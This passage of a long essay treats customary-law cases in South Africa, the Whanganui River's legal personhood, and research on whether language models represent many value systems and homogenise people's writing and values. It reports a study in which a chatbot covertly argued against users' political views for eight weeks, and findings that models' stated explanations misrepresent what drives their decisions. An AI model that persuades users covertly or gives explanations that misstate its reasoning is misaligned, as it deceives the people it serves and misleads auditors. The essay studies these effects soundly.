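Pius Langa, then deputy chief justice, wrote the majority judgment. He contrasted official customary law, the version in statutes, textbooks and old cases, with living customary law, the rules as people had adapted them to new circumstances. The inheritance rule came from a way of life in which the heir took on the dead man's duties along with his property and usually lived with the people he had to support. In a modern city, an heir could sell the house and leave its occupants homeless. Officials had kept the rule after the conditions that justified it had largely disappeared.

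The majority found that the rule unfairly discriminated against women and against children born outside marriage. It replaced the rule with the country's general inheritance statute, adjusted for men who left more than one wife. The judges did not apply living custom because practice varied from family to family and they lacked enough evidence to say what the living rule was. Families could still agree on a different division, within limits that protected the vulnerable. Justice Sandile Ngcobo, who dissented in part, wanted to keep the customary rule and develop it so that women could inherit. The majority thought that developing the rule case by case in the courts would be too slow and uncertain.

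The two girls became their father's heirs, a result that is hard to regret. But although the court recognized that a living norm existed behind the official one, it decided the case under a statute because it couldn't establish what the living norm was. A central authority that respects living values in principle may still replace them because it doesn't know what they are.

### Shilubana and a community that changed its rule

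Four years later, in *Shilubana v Nwamitwa* (2008), the court could identify a change in custom. Fofoza Nwamitwa, chief of the Valoyi community in the northern province of Limpopo, died in 1968 without a son. Custom excluded his eldest daughter, Phylia Shilubana, so his brother Richard became chief. In 1996 the royal family resolved that a daughter could now be heir, because the new Constitution made women and men equal, and that the chieftainship should go to Shilubana. When Richard died in 2001, his son Sidwell claimed the position. Two lower courts sided with Sidwell because they found that past practice gave the Valoyi authorities no power to make such a change.

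The Constitutional Court reversed them. Under an older test, from a 1921 case about fishermen, courts recognized a custom only if people had observed it uniformly for a long time. The judges saw that no community could ever change its law under this test, because any new rule departs from past practice. They held that courts should consider both a community's traditions and its current practice, and should respect its right to develop its own law. Courts must weigh that right against the need for certainty, the protection of people's existing rights and the Constitution.

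This let the judges accept a new rule without writing it. The Valoyi authorities had made the change and given their reasons. The court asked whether they had the power to make it and whether the result was compatible with the Constitution. It didn't tell other communities whom to choose as chief. An AI that learned Valoyi custom from past successions would probably have picked Sidwell, as the lower courts did, because all of those successions had gone to men. To reach the court's answer, it would have to treat the 1996 resolution as an act that changed the rule, rather than as an exception to a long trend.

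The approach works best when somebody with recognized authority announces a change, as the Valoyi royal family did when it passed a resolution that a court could read. But customs also change without a resolution, as when widows stay in their homes and nobody makes them leave. If courts recognize mainly what chiefs and royal families decide, they may repeat the colonial officials' mistake of listening to the people who were easiest to consult.

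A later case shows how hard it can be to identify a less formal norm. In *Mayelane v Ngwenyama* (2013), the court had to decide whether a Tsonga man needed his first wife's consent to marry a second. The judges asked for more evidence after the hearing and received statements from traditional leaders, scholars and people in polygamous marriages, who didn't all agree. The majority concluded that custom required the husband to inform his first wife, then came close to writing the custom themselves by developing the rule to require her consent.

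### A river with legal personality

The Whanganui River, on New Zealand's North Island, is the nearest real counterpart to the river in the gorge. Whanganui Māori regard it as an ancestor, and they had contested the government's control of it since the nineteenth century. In 2017 Parliament passed the Te Awa Tupua (Whanganui River Claims Settlement) Act. It recognizes the river, from the mountains to the sea, as "an indivisible and living whole" and gives it the rights, duties and liabilities of a legal person. It also sets out four values, including "I am the River and the River is me".

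Two people jointly hold an office called Te Pou Tupua, which speaks for the river. The iwi, or tribes, with interests in the river nominate one and the government nominates the other, but both must act in the river's interests. Officials making decisions under many other laws must take account of the river's status and values when those decisions affect it. The Act also created a strategy group of up to 17 members, with seats for iwi, local councils, farming, tourism, conservation and the electricity company Genesis Energy.

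The clearest legal change is that the Act transferred the government-owned parts of the riverbed to the river itself, so Te Pou Tupua now acts for the owner. There is also some evidence that people now plan projects differently. Councils and local hapū, or subtribes, adopted the Act's four values as the framework for rebuilding the port at Whanganui, and the hapū are partners in the project. But New Zealand's planning law already required councils to consider Māori relationships with water, so some of this cooperation might have happened anyway.

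The river's flow is a harder test. Since the 1970s a hydroelectric scheme has diverted water from the Whanganui's headwaters to power stations in another catchment. Iwi challenged the scheme's new permits, and in 2004 the Environment Court cut their length from 35 years to ten so that the parties could try to reach an understanding. Higher courts rejected the shorter term, and the permits run until 2039. The 2017 Act left existing private property rights and rights to water as they were, and Genesis's permits to divert the water do not depend on it.

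By the removal test, the ancestor has some influence over the port and the riverbed but little so far over the largest diversion. That could change when the permits expire, because officials will have to take account of the river's status when they consider new ones. The settlement has also changed disputes in a way that measuring the water would not show. Iwi no longer have to begin each one by persuading officials that their relationship with the river matters, because that is already established in law.

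### Who may revise the norm and who has the last word

The cases differ in how much say they leave to the people who live by a norm.

| Case | Who may revise the norm | Who has the last word |
|---|---|---|
| UNESCO's lists | Practitioners, though states write the nominations | A committee of states, but only on the listing |
| Natal's code of custom | The colonial legislature | The colonial government |
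| *Bhe* | Parliament, with some room for families to agree | The Constitutional Court |
| *Shilubana* | The Valoyi authorities | The Constitutional Court |
| Te Awa Tupua | Iwi interpret the values, but only Parliament can amend the Act | Courts on its meaning, Parliament on its survival |

UNESCO has the least power over the people concerned. A healer in Malawi can ignore the festival and keep treating patients, but a daughter in Natal could not ignore the code if a magistrate enforced it. This probably explains why listing tends to create a second version of a practice alongside the original, while codification could push the original out of the courts. The river AI would be more like the magistrate, because an inaccurate entry about the ancestor in its objective would determine where the water went, whereas the same entry in a heritage list might annoy the elders.

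All three bodies that decide real disputes leave the final decision to a central authority, as the argument for a strong guardian would recommend. *Shilubana* suggests that a central authority can keep that power and still let others write the norm. In the gorge case, the AI would check who had changed the community's position on the clinic, whether they were entitled to speak for the community, and whether the change would seriously harm anyone, but not whether the new position matched its own account of the belief. The court could take this approach partly because Shilubana and her cousin had lawyers and could contest each other's account of Valoyi custom in public. AI systems would have to be designed to give people that kind of standing.

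The power to check practices can become a power to choose among them. UNESCO excludes practices that conflict with human rights, and the court in *Bhe* struck down a customary inheritance rule for a similar reason. Few people would want that rule back. But a central authority that accepts only values compatible with its own will preserve less variety than its lists suggest, and it will have a respectable reason for each exclusion. South Africa's judges at least had to publish their reasons, and Ngcobo published his dissent.

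### Why these cases can't give a success rate

The number of practices transferred off UNESCO's urgent list is a poor measure of success. Three Chinese practices followed Xoan in 2024, according to China Daily (2025). EAFF's *UNESCO adds 67 new elements to the Intangible Cultural Heritage Lists* (2025) reports two more the following year, and Xinhua reports one from Brazil in 2026. Dividing this total of at least seven by the 903 practices on the lists would not give a success rate, because most of them were never on the urgent list. Counting only those that were would not be much better, because governments choose which practices to nominate and then supply much of the evidence that their own programmes worked. Participants at the 2012 forum complained that evaluators took this information at face value.

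Court cases are selected differently. A dispute reaches the Constitutional Court only if somebody has the money or support to pursue it for years. Communities that let daughters inherit without a quarrel produce no judgments, and neither do widows who lose their houses and never find a lawyer. The Whanganui settlement followed more than a century of organized campaigning, and it drew attention partly because few rivers had anything like it. As with revived languages, people tend to write about the striking cases.

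A better comparison is possible for heritage, because the committee sometimes rejects nominations or sends them back. Researchers could spend twenty years following practices that it narrowly accepted or narrowly refused, counting learners, teachers and performances in the original setting the same way for both groups. The groups would still differ, because some nominations failed, according to the forum's report, when the state hadn't shown that the community took part. A practice whose community has little say might decline whether or not it is listed.

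## Tests of whether language models can represent many value systems

A comparison like that would take heritage researchers twenty years, but researchers who study language models can put the same question to a model thousands of times. They have built many tests of whether one model can represent the values of many people. Most aim at one of three targets that *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* (Sorensen, Moore and colleagues, 2024) defined.

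### Three targets for one question

Under Overton pluralism, a model's answer covers every reasonable view. The name comes from the Overton window, the range of ideas that the public finds acceptable at a given time. Under steerable pluralism, a model answers faithfully from whatever perspective the user specifies. Under distributional pluralism, a model gives each answer as often as a chosen population does.

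Suppose someone in the valley asks whether the dam should release water to the gorge in a dry spring.

| Target | A good response | What a test checks |
|---|---|---|
| Overton | Explains the case for the farms, the case for the fish, and the belief that a dry riverbed injures an ancestor | Whether any reasonable view is missing |
| Steerable | Asked to answer as an elder of the gorge, gives the answer an elder would give | Whether the answer fits the perspective |
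| Distributional | Over 1,000 repeats, gives each answer as often as the valley's people do | Whether the proportions match |

Each target can fail a small community. Sorensen and colleagues count an answer as reasonable if there is suggestive evidence for it, or if "significant swaths of the population would agree". The gorge has 0.6% of the valley's people, so a developer who applies these criteria strictly could leave the ancestor out. If only people in the gorge hold the belief, a distributional model would express it about six times in 1,000. A steerable model would present the belief fully, but only if a user thinks to ask for it. Sorensen and colleagues also warn that steering towards a broadly defined group can produce a stereotype.

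### Rewarding a model for covering more views

In *Overton Pluralistic Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models*, Fu, Son and Bogunovic (2026) trained small models to present a range of views even when the user doesn't ask for one. They started with 218,000 situations, each paired with several moral perspectives. After removing near-duplicates, they made sure every situation they kept had at least five distinct views, which served as the reference list.

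The model first imitated about 16,000 examples by a larger model, each with a list of views followed by a summary. It then wrote several answers to each situation. A program scored them, and training made the answers that beat the group's average more likely. The score had three parts:

- **Coverage**, worth up to 1.5 points, is the share of the reference views that the answer includes.
- **Uniqueness**, worth up to 0.3, is the share of the answer's own views that are distinct from each other.
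- **Format**, worth up to 0.2, rewards the expected layout.

Suppose the reference list has five views and an answer lists six. Four of the six match different reference views, and two are near-duplicates of each other. The answer's coverage is 4/5, or 80%, and its uniqueness is 5/6, or 83%. Each listed view can match only one reference view, so a vague view that fits several of them counts only once. Uniqueness matters more than its small weight suggests. When Fu and colleagues removed it, the answers kept getting longer during training, because extra sentences gave the model more chances of a match.

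The table shows results for one of their models, Qwen3-8B, and for OpenAI's much larger GPT-5.4. The first score, from 0 to 100, measures how well the answers support the reference views. The second comes from a separate benchmark that Fu and colleagues did not train on.

| Model | Own test | Separate benchmark |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, with instructions to list views | 27.3 | 0.337 |
| Qwen3-8B, after training | 47.2 | 0.428 |
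| GPT-5.4, with instructions to list views | 39.2 | 0.441 |

Training clearly helped the small model. It beat GPT-5.4 only on questions from the same source as its training data, but it came close on the others.

The reference lists are the weak point. Fu and colleagues call them human perspectives, but according to their ethics statement, a language model generated the original views and people then checked them. The researchers acknowledge that the lists may favour the values of majority groups. If the list for a question about dams had no entry for ancestors, a model could get full marks for coverage without mentioning ancestors.

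### Following an institution's policy

A model will usually change its answer if a user tells it to answer as a judge or a villager. In their survey of the field, *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models*, Wu and Bodhwani (2026) point out that this change is not enough unless it brings the answer closer to what such people actually think.

Weller and Barkett (2026), in *Whose Alignment?*, tested this with 1,000 decisions by the European Court of Human Rights on the right to a fair trial. A language model coded each case for 45 yes-or-no features, such as delay or access to a lawyer. Weller and Barkett then fitted a formula that predicted the court's decisions from these features, with a weight for how strongly each feature tended to influence the result. They fitted the same kind of formula to the decisions of ten language models and scored how closely each model's weights matched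 the court's. A score of 1 means the model and the court weighted the features in the same proportions, 0 means the weights were unrelated, and a negative score means they tended to point in opposite directions.

Without guidance, the scores ranged from −0.21 for GPT-5.4-nano to 0.84 for GPT-5.4-mini. Weller and Barkett then told each model which features the court had treated as strong, moderate or weak signs. GPT-5.4-nano's score rose to about 0.7, and Claude Haiku 4.5's rose from −0.06 to about 0.6. Eight of the ten models agreed more closely with the court, though only three of the gains were statistically significant. Some models had little room to improve.

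This is a stricter test than asking for a judge's opinion, because a model can reach the right verdict for the wrong reasons. But the formula captures only part of how judges reason. It scored 0.71 at predicting the court's own decisions, on a measure where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

*VALUEFLOW* (2026) adds a measure of how strongly an answer expresses a value, as well as which side it takes. Two elders may both favour releasing water from a dam, but one would regret a dry riverbed while the other would lie down in front of the dam's gates. A test of direction alone would give them the same score.

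### Matching a population's answers

Jo (2026), in *Distributional Alignment of LLMs and Its Generalization Properties*, trained a very small model, Llama-3.2 1B, on 1,506 multiple-choice questions from American opinion surveys. Jo trained the model to give each option a probability equal to its share of the respondents, rather than treating the most popular option as the correct answer. On one question, 53.8% of respondents said spending more on education should be a top priority for the federal government, 34.0% called it important but not a top priority, 8.2% called it a lower priority, and 3.9% opposed it, so these percentages were the model's target probabilities.

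Jo measured the error by calculating how far probability would have to move along the ordered options to reproduce the survey. On questions the model had not seen, the average error fell from 0.22 before training to 0.13 afterwards. A much cruder method, which uses a single setting to adjust how concentrated all the model's answers are, reduced the error to 0.17. Roughly half the gain may therefore come from making the model less certain, rather than from teaching it what Americans think.

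When Jo trained the model on answers from the game show *Family Feud*, it matched people's answers better but lost some of its ability to write creatively. A developer who used this method on a general assistant would have to check its performance on many tasks unrelated to opinions.

### A perfect match that gets both groups wrong

Wu and Bodhwani reviewed 70 works publicly available by mid-October 2026. Only 29 named both a target and a group of real people whose judgements defined success. Those 29 covered 38 combinations of target and group: 18 distributional, 16 steerable and four Overton. The four Overton studies all used a general population, and none asked the members of a particular country or subgroup which views they regarded as reasonable. Wu and Bodhwani caution that these counts describe the works they selected, not the whole field.

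A hypothetical example shows why the choice of group matters. Two groups of equal size answer a question with two options, A and B.

| | People who choose A | Model's answers that choose A | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group 1 | 80% | 20% | 0.6 |
| Group 2 | 20% | 80% | 0.6 |
| Everyone | 50% | 50% | 0 |

The error is half the sum of the differences for the two options. In Group 1, the model is wrong by 0.6 on both A and B, so the error is half of 1.2, or 0.6. The model gets each group almost exactly backwards, but the mistakes cancel, so it matches the whole population perfectly.

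A small group can disappear even without such a cancellation. If a model always replaced the belief in the ancestor with some other answer, its error for the whole valley would be only about 0.006. Testing the gorge separately would expose the omission, but small samples make this difficult. If 80% of 40 survey respondents from the gorge agreed with a statement, the true figure could easily be 12 points higher or lower. Wu and Bodhwani therefore recommend reporting each group's size and the uncertainty along with the score.

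*Socially Grounded Agentic AI* (2026) argues that distributional pluralism, in which a model matches the percentage of people who hold each view, can look neutral while obscuring the social processes that produced those views. If the dam dries up the riverbed and young people leave the gorge, fewer people in the valley will hold the belief in the next survey. A model that matched the new figures would accurately express the belief less often, but the figures would not show that the dam caused the decline.

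### Describing a group and answering as its member

A model can describe a group's opinions well and then answer differently when asked to respond as a member of that group. Liu, Kaneko and Chu (2026), in *Speak vs. Know*, measured this gap with questions from the World Values Survey, which covers 66 countries and regions. They asked three models to state the percentage of a country's people who would choose each option. They also asked the models to answer as a typical person from that country, and recorded the probability each model gave each option.

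The written percentages matched the surveys better, scoring between 0.84 and 0.88 on a scale where 1 is a perfect match, while the models' own answers scored between 0.77 and 0.80. But on 37% of the questions, the option with the highest written percentage was not the one the model was most likely to choose. A researcher who tested only the written percentages would credit the model with opinions it might never express when answering as a member of the group.

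A model can score well on a country even when its training data included little text from there. One model, prompted without a country to represent, wrote percentages that matched Mongolians' answers better than those of 64 of the other countries and regions, although it had been trained on hardly any Mongolian text. Mongolians' answers happened to be spread almost evenly over the options, so a vague guess matched them well. Liu and colleagues propose blending the two kinds of estimate. Their blend nearly always keeps the model's most likely answer, so it describes the model more faithfully but doesn't make that answer more representative.

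Models' advice shows a similar loss of variety. In *Evaluating Alignment of Behavioral Dispositions in LLMs*, Taubenfeld, Gekhman and colleagues (2026) wrote 2,262 everyday dilemmas with two possible actions each, and asked ten people to choose between them. They then asked 25 models for advice, 20 times per dilemma. On dilemmas where people split about evenly, a typical model recommended the same action more than 91% of the time. When the researchers took one answer from each of ten models of different families, more than 83% of the answers still agreed, so someone who consulted a second assistant would usually get the same advice.

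The study instructed the models to commit to one action, so it doesn't show how often they would otherwise present both sides. The dilemmas were about traits such as empathy and assertiveness, not religious or moral traditions. Taubenfeld and colleagues don't claim that an assistant should choose its advice at random to match the population. They found that the values the models professed in questionnaires poorly predicted their advice. For example, models that endorsed thinking before acting often recommended the impulsive choice.

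### Whether one model can play many people

If a model could play many people convincingly, a central system might consult simulated elders, farmers and city residents instead of real ones. The simulated elders would have to keep thinking like elders while arguing with the others.

Kong, Lai and colleagues (*Multi-LLM Systems Exhibit Robust Semantic Collapse*, 2026) let three copies of a model talk to each other with no topic, task or outside information. They converted each block of ten rounds into a list of numbers representing its meaning, and measured how far the conversation moved from its starting point. In 15 conversations of 1,000 rounds, the agents kept using new words, but the meaning soon stopped changing. The average distance between the second half of a conversation and its first ten rounds was only 0.19, where 0 means the same meaning and 1 means no similarity.

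They tried 13 kinds of remedy, including more random word choice, changes to the agents' memory, models from different companies in one conversation, and training that rewarded diversity. None reliably produced a wider range of coherent ideas. The diversity training made separate conversations differ more, but only because each became incoherent in a different way.

Giving the agents personas did not prevent the convergence either. In one version, the three agents had sensory, analytical and storytelling styles of thinking. In another, they had biographies of the scholars Herbert Simon, Judea Pearl and Deborah Mayo. The agents had no value systems to defend and nothing to decide, so the study doesn't show that an agent playing an elder would give up the ancestor. Its main measure couldn't show this anyway, because three agents that kept repeating three different views would also stay close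 to where they began.

A better measure for this purpose is the spread of meanings within a conversation, which fell by only 0.02 between the early and late rounds. In a separate comparison, Reddit discussions between people, matched for topic and length, scored 0.31 higher than the models' discussions. This suggests that the models' conversations started out narrow, more than that they narrowed as the models talked.

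Studies of opinions have found similar results. In *Redundancy Is Not Independence* (2026), groups of agents ended up less diverse than the same agents working alone in 98 of 108 comparisons. But the agents working alone had already lost 44% of their variance on average, so peer pressure is only part of the cause. Peer pressure does seem to be stronger among models than among people. In *From Process Loss to Assembly Bonus* (2026), model agents changed their answers to fit their peers more than human participants did.

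Personas increase the diversity of opinions more when the agents don't interact. In *More Is Not More* (2026), personas raised a measure of opinion diversity by 82% when a model generated opinions over several turns, but by only 15% when agents talked to each other. Agents with different personas gradually came to give the same account, in which childhood forms an attitude, the media reinforce it and exposure to other people corrects it.

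Other experiments found more lasting differences. *Who Am I, and Who Else Is Here?* (El Kandoussi, 2026) compared groups of different models with groups of copies of one model. The members' patterns of behaviour had an average similarity of 0.56 in the mixed groups and 0.85 in the groups of copies, where 1 means identical. Similarity in the mixed groups rose to 0.77 when the agents could see which models they were talking to. These figures measure behaviour in conversation, however, and two agents can behave differently while holding the same values.

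In *Collective Opinion Dynamics in Structured LLM Populations* (2026), opposing opinions largely survived when agents talked only to others who shared their view, much as separation helps minority languages. The result also depended on which model played the agents. In *When Your AI Agent Succumbs to Peer-Pressure* (2025), 20% of the agents in a network began with a minority opinion. A minority answer of "no" survived in several kinds of network, but a minority answer of "yes" quickly vanished in all of them. In *Bias Amplification in Multi-Agent Network* (2026), a few agents that never changed their position gradually drew neutral agents towards it.

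A designer could therefore probably keep a simulated minority stable by isolating it, using a different model for it, or preventing it from changing its views. But real elders change their minds, as people in the gorge did about the clinic. If a designer fixes a simulated elder's view, we can't use the simulation to predict what the community would decide next.

Kong and colleagues, whose tests included GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5, found no sign that more capable models converged less, but they accept that future models or untried methods might avoid the problem. They also gave the agents no new information apart from some random disturbances, whereas a simulated elder could receive news from the gorge every morning.

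### Why a good archive would pass

If researchers solved all these problems, a model that scored perfectly on all three targets would include the ancestor among the valley's reasonable views, answer as an elder would, and give the right proportions for every hamlet. But the river AI that recites the genealogy and allocates the water as if nobody held the belief could do all of this too. The tests measure how a model answers questions about values, and a good archive with a fluent librarian could give the same answers. Greater capability won't remove this limit, because a more capable model would also be better at storing and retrieving records.

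Low scores are more informative, because an AI that can't tell what the elders would think about a new clinic is unlikely to give their view the right influence over it. The AI could still obey a fixed rule it didn't understand, as the allocator in the gorge obeyed the old charter, but it would need to understand the elders' belief to apply it to a case nobody had foreseen.

An assistant's answers are also its actions, so the difference between representing a value and acting on it is smaller for an assistant. If millions of people take its advice, a narrow range of recommendations directly affects what they do. The study of everyday dilemmas is therefore better evidence about influence than a quiz on national opinions, although advice changes decisions only when people follow it.

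Wu and Bodhwani separate learning what people believe from deciding how a system should act on those beliefs. The river AI could estimate the opinions of people in the gorge perfectly and then maximize the total water everyone receives, which would leave the gorge with none. None of the three targets tests how a system acts on the beliefs it has learned.

### What a test of active influence would measure

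To test active influence, researchers could apply the removal test to an AI that has to divide something scarce. They would also need to repeat the decisions without removing anything, because many models give varying answers to the same question. If 6 of 200 allocations differ between two identical runs, and 9 differ after removing the ancestor, the belief may account for only about three of the nine differences, or for none.

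Removing a value system from a language model is hard. For example, the training data may have included texts about river ancestors, and instructing the model to ignore them might not work. Researchers could train a second model without those texts, but this would be expensive and might change the model in other ways. It would be easier to design a coordinating system that kept each community's values in a separate component, which an auditor could switch off.

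Weller and Barkett's second experiment comes close to such a test, because it measures what influences a model's decisions. They gave five models 1,000 applications from a German consumer-credit dataset and analysed a balanced set of 600. The lender's past decisions had given some weight to applicants' sex and marital status, and to their foreign-worker status. When the researchers described the lender's policy, the models relied more on ordinary signs of risk. For example, the weight on an applicant's checking account rose from 0.18 to 0.35 on average. But the weight on foreign-worker status fell in four of the models and did not rise in the fifth.

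The models' explanations were a poor guide to how they weighed factors in their decisions. Claude Haiku 4.5 labelled foreign-worker status as highly important in 56.8% of cases, but the status had little effect on its decisions, so an auditor who read only the explanations would have overestimated its influence.

Most people would be glad that the models didn't copy the lender's discrimination, but the same pattern could do harm in the gorge. A model might adopt the elders' knowledge of fish and sediment but ignore their belief about the ancestor, while still rating that belief "highly important" in every report. Weller and Barkett can't yet say whether the models didn't copy the policy because it was discriminatory or because they were unable to follow it. All five did badly at the task, matching the records in 44% to 54% of their decisions, compared with 71.5% for a simple formula. The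 experiment also added a policy instead of removing one, and nobody gained or lost a loan.

*Investigating LLM-Powered Dissenting Minority Support in Power-Imbalanced Group Decision-Making* (2026) studied human groups in which an AI helped junior participants who disagreed with senior ones. When the AI made counterarguments, the juniors were somewhat more satisfied, but the groups' final decisions matched the seniors' preferences about 80% of the time. Measuring only satisfaction would have overstated how much the AI helped. Even the other 20% doesn't show the juniors' influence, because the seniors might have changed their minds without them. Testing this would require similar groups with no juniors.

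These experiments don't test revision, though it would be fairly easy to do so. Researchers could give a model the facts of the *Shilubana* case and ask it to name the next chief. To pass, it would have to follow the royal family's resolution rather than the long record of male chiefs.

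## How AI use changes people's values and writing

A model that passed the *Shilubana* test would follow a community that changed its mind, but the model's output might be part of the reason for the change. Researchers have begun to measure how far AI changes what people write, think of and care about. Some assign volunteers at random to work with or without an AI. These experiments give good evidence of cause but often cover less than an hour. Other researchers compare large collections of writing from before and after the release of ChatGPT in November 2022. These comparisons cover years of ordinary use, but the cause of any change is harder to establish.

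### Essays about food and festivals

For *AI Suggestions Homogenize Writing Toward Western Styles and Diminish Cultural Nuances* (2024), Agarwal, Naaman and Vashistha asked 60 Indians and 58 Americans to write four short pieces in English. Three were about their favourite food, public figure and festival, and the fourth was an email asking a boss for two weeks' leave. As they typed, 65 of the 118 saw suggestions of up to ten words from OpenAI's GPT-4o, which they could accept by pressing a key. The first food the model suggested was always pizza or sushi, and the first festival was always Christmas, although nobody had told it to be American.

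A program turned each essay into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and scored how closely the embeddings matched, with 1 as a perfect match. The average similarity between Indian and American essays was 0.48 without AI and 0.54 with it, a difference of 0.44 standard deviations (d = 0.44). A standard deviation measures how widely individual scores spread. The Indians' writing seems to have shifted more, since their AI-assisted essays came closer to unaided American writing (d = 0.22) than the Americans' assisted essays came to unaided Indian writing (d = 0.12).

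A second program correctly predicted the writer's country 90.6% of the time for text written without AI and 83.5% for text written with it. On the emails, which mention no dishes or festivals, its accuracy fell from 82.9% to 60%, so AI use changed more than the names of dishes and festivals. One Indian who wrote about Diwali without AI described worshipping the goddess Lakshmi with the family, while another who used AI wrote mostly about lights, sweets, gifts and happy gatherings.

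There is much less evidence that anyone's preferences changed. Three of the 24 Indians who wrote without AI chose Christmas as their favourite festival, almost the same proportion as the five of 36 who wrote with it. Sushi appeared in three of the assisted essays and none of the others. The significance tests for similarity also treated 6,960 pairs of essays as independent, although only 118 people wrote them, so the results are less certain than they look. Participants filled in a questionnaire about values, but Agarwal and colleagues used it to confirm that the two nationalities differed, not to test whether AI had changed anyone's values. The trial shows that AI altered how people described Diwali, but not that Diwali mattered less to them.

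The Indians' vocabulary also became more varied with AI, rising to the American level. A researcher who counted distinct words in the same essays would have reported a gain in diversity.

### Who supplies the idea

AI can help a writer find something to say or help with the wording afterwards. In *Human diversity fuels collective creativity that large language models cannot simulate or sustain*, Dong and Yakura (2026) tested these two uses separately. They asked 644 people, about half of them native English speakers, to write metaphors for four experiences, such as sitting through the most boring class they had ever taken. One group worked alone. Another received five complete suggestions from GPT-4o before writing. A third group wrote their own metaphors and then received five suggestions for explaining each one.

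The table shows how closely the average metaphor resembled the others on the same topic. A higher number means a narrower range of ideas.

| Condition | Native speakers | Non-native speakers |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 0.421 | 0.398 |
| AI suggests metaphors | 0.457 | 0.451 |
| AI suggests explanations | 0.426 | 0.409 |

AI-supplied ideas narrowed the range of metaphors that both native and non-native speakers produced. Without AI, the non-native speakers' metaphors were more varied than the native speakers'. With AI-supplied ideas, there was no detectable difference between the groups, but a direct test of whether AI had changed the gap was inconclusive.

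The study's design made the result in the last row likely, so it offers only weak reassurance to people who use AI only as an editor. The main measure covered only the metaphors, and in that condition the AI suggested only explanations. When Dong and Yakura measured the metaphors and explanations together, the third group's texts were more alike than unaided ones and no longer differed significantly from the second group's. People kept their own ideas because the AI didn't suggest any, but their style converged.

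An AI that edits a whole text may also change its ideas. In *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language*, Abdulhai, White and colleagues (2026) took 86 essays about self-driving cars that students had written in 2021, along with an expert's comments on each. They had three language models revise the essays and compared the results with the students' own revisions. The models changed the meaning more than the students did and tended to push every essay in the same direction, even when asked to correct only the grammar. One student had argued that America wasn't ready for self-driving cars because their advantages didn't outweigh their drawbacks. Claude Haiku's grammar edit changed this to say that the drawbacks didn't outweigh the advantages, but kept the conclusion that America wasn't ready.

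In a separate trial by Abdulhai and colleagues, 100 Americans wrote about whether money leads to happiness, and 55 of them could use an AI. Essays by heavy users were nearly 70% more likely to stay neutral. This figure is hard to interpret because participants chose how much to use the AI, and 12 refused to use it for the essay. People without a firm opinion may have been the most willing to let it write for them. Heavy users also said more often that their essay was less creative and not in their own voice.

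Writers still have a reason to accept the AI's ideas. In the metaphor study, 351 people rated the metaphors without knowing which ones involved AI. They found metaphors that used AI-supplied ideas more fitting, and also more original when the writers were native speakers. Each writer could therefore gain from a tool that narrowed the range of the whole group. *Linguistic Monoculture in LLM-Assisted Language Use* models this conflict mathematically, with people conforming more than is best for everyone because they ignore what their distinctiveness is worth to others. In that model, conformity need not erase every difference. If all writers settle halfway between their preferred style and that of a fixed, shared AI, the differences between them shrink by half.

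Dong and Yakura also tested whether AI could replace the writers. They described each participant's age, education, native language, politics and other characteristics to three models, and asked the models to write as that person. In the main comparison, every simulated group's writing was less varied than every human group's, including that of the people who had received AI ideas. The best model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, reached about 75% of the unaided writers' diversity. The gap narrowed but did not close when the simulated non-native speakers wrote in their own languages first. More random word choice also helped, up to the point where about one word in seven from GPT-4o mini was gibberish.

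Groups made only of models had shown a similar lack of variety in conversation. This is a concern for Forethought's superreflector, who hopes to replace the people who hold a tradition with an AI that argues for them. But a one-line metaphor about a boring class is very different from a moral outlook, and stronger models may do better.

### Stated values after a short conversation

Few studies measure values directly. In *Deflecting the Value Compass*, Rahman, Sadek and Desai (2026) asked 200 American adults to advise people facing real dilemmas, such as whether to take a better-paid job in another city when a partner preferred to stay. After each of three dilemmas, participants rated how much they resembled people with various priorities. Before advising on the second dilemma, 150 participants discussed it with ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini, while the other 50 read a fixed, AI-written summary.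 The chatbots had instructions to help people think without recommending anything or promoting any value.

The people who talked with an AI moved towards personal concerns, such as achievement, and away from social ones, such as tradition and care for others. On a six-point scale, they moved between 0.31 and 0.43 points further than those who only read (d = 0.37 to 0.51). Most of this shift came from higher ratings for personal success, while their ratings for caring about others fell very little. By the third dilemma, which nobody discussed with an AI, the difference had disappeared.

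Although people moved in the same direction, Rahman and colleagues found no sign that they had come to rank values more alike or give more similar advice. Participants borrowed words and ideas from their own conversations, which all differed. After the third dilemma, people did differ less in how strongly they favoured some values over others. That finding needs replicating, because it appeared after the main shift had faded and arose partly from a growing spread among those who had only read. With 50 people in each group, the study could also have missed a modest convergence. The conversations took about four minutes longer than the reading, so some of the shift may have come from extra time to think.

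A change that fades by the next task can still matter if someone makes a decision in the meantime. For example, the river AI might get a distorted answer if it asked a household about the ancestor right after discussing the drought with them.

### Eight weeks of covert persuasion

The shift towards personal concerns was apparently accidental. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, tried to change people's minds on purpose. They built a chatbot and recruited 3,160 voters to use it for everyday tasks. After four weeks, one group's chatbot began arguing against each person's view of universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone, whenever it could do so naturally in conversation. The others kept an ordinary chatbot, and some of them had a single, openly persuasive conversation about basic income at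 the end.

Eight weeks of covert argument moved opinion by 0.034 standard deviations, while one open conversation moved it by 0.36. On a proposal to pay everyone $1,500 a month, the covert argument shifted opinion by about 1 percentage point, which could easily be chance, and the open conversation shifted it by about 21.

The main obstacle was that basic income seldom came up. The chatbot raised it in about 3.4% of conversations, and 40% of the people in the covert group never encountered it, even after the researchers added features that encouraged talk about the economy. But this was only part of the explanation, because adjusting for people the arguments never reached raised the estimate to just 0.068. A typical covert conversation contained 54 words about basic income, compared with 212 in a typical open one. Participants also rated the covert chatbot as slightly more biased and were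 less willing to keep using it.

The comparison somewhat overstates the effect of the open conversation, because Velez and colleagues measured that effect immediately. They also note that a company could train a model to persuade, which might work better than adding an instruction. Still, this is the best evidence against the fear that an ordinary chatbot can quietly change what millions of people think.

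The evidence is less reassuring about a coordinating system, because the river would come up every time people in the gorge consulted the river AI. In a side experiment, Velez and colleagues paid participants to discuss social media with a chatbot that presented it favourably. Opinions moved by 0.17 standard deviations, and a shift of 0.10 remained three weeks later. People may change their minds more readily about a policy than about an ancestor, and none of these trials tested a belief that someone had grown up with.

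### When a measure of similarity measures length

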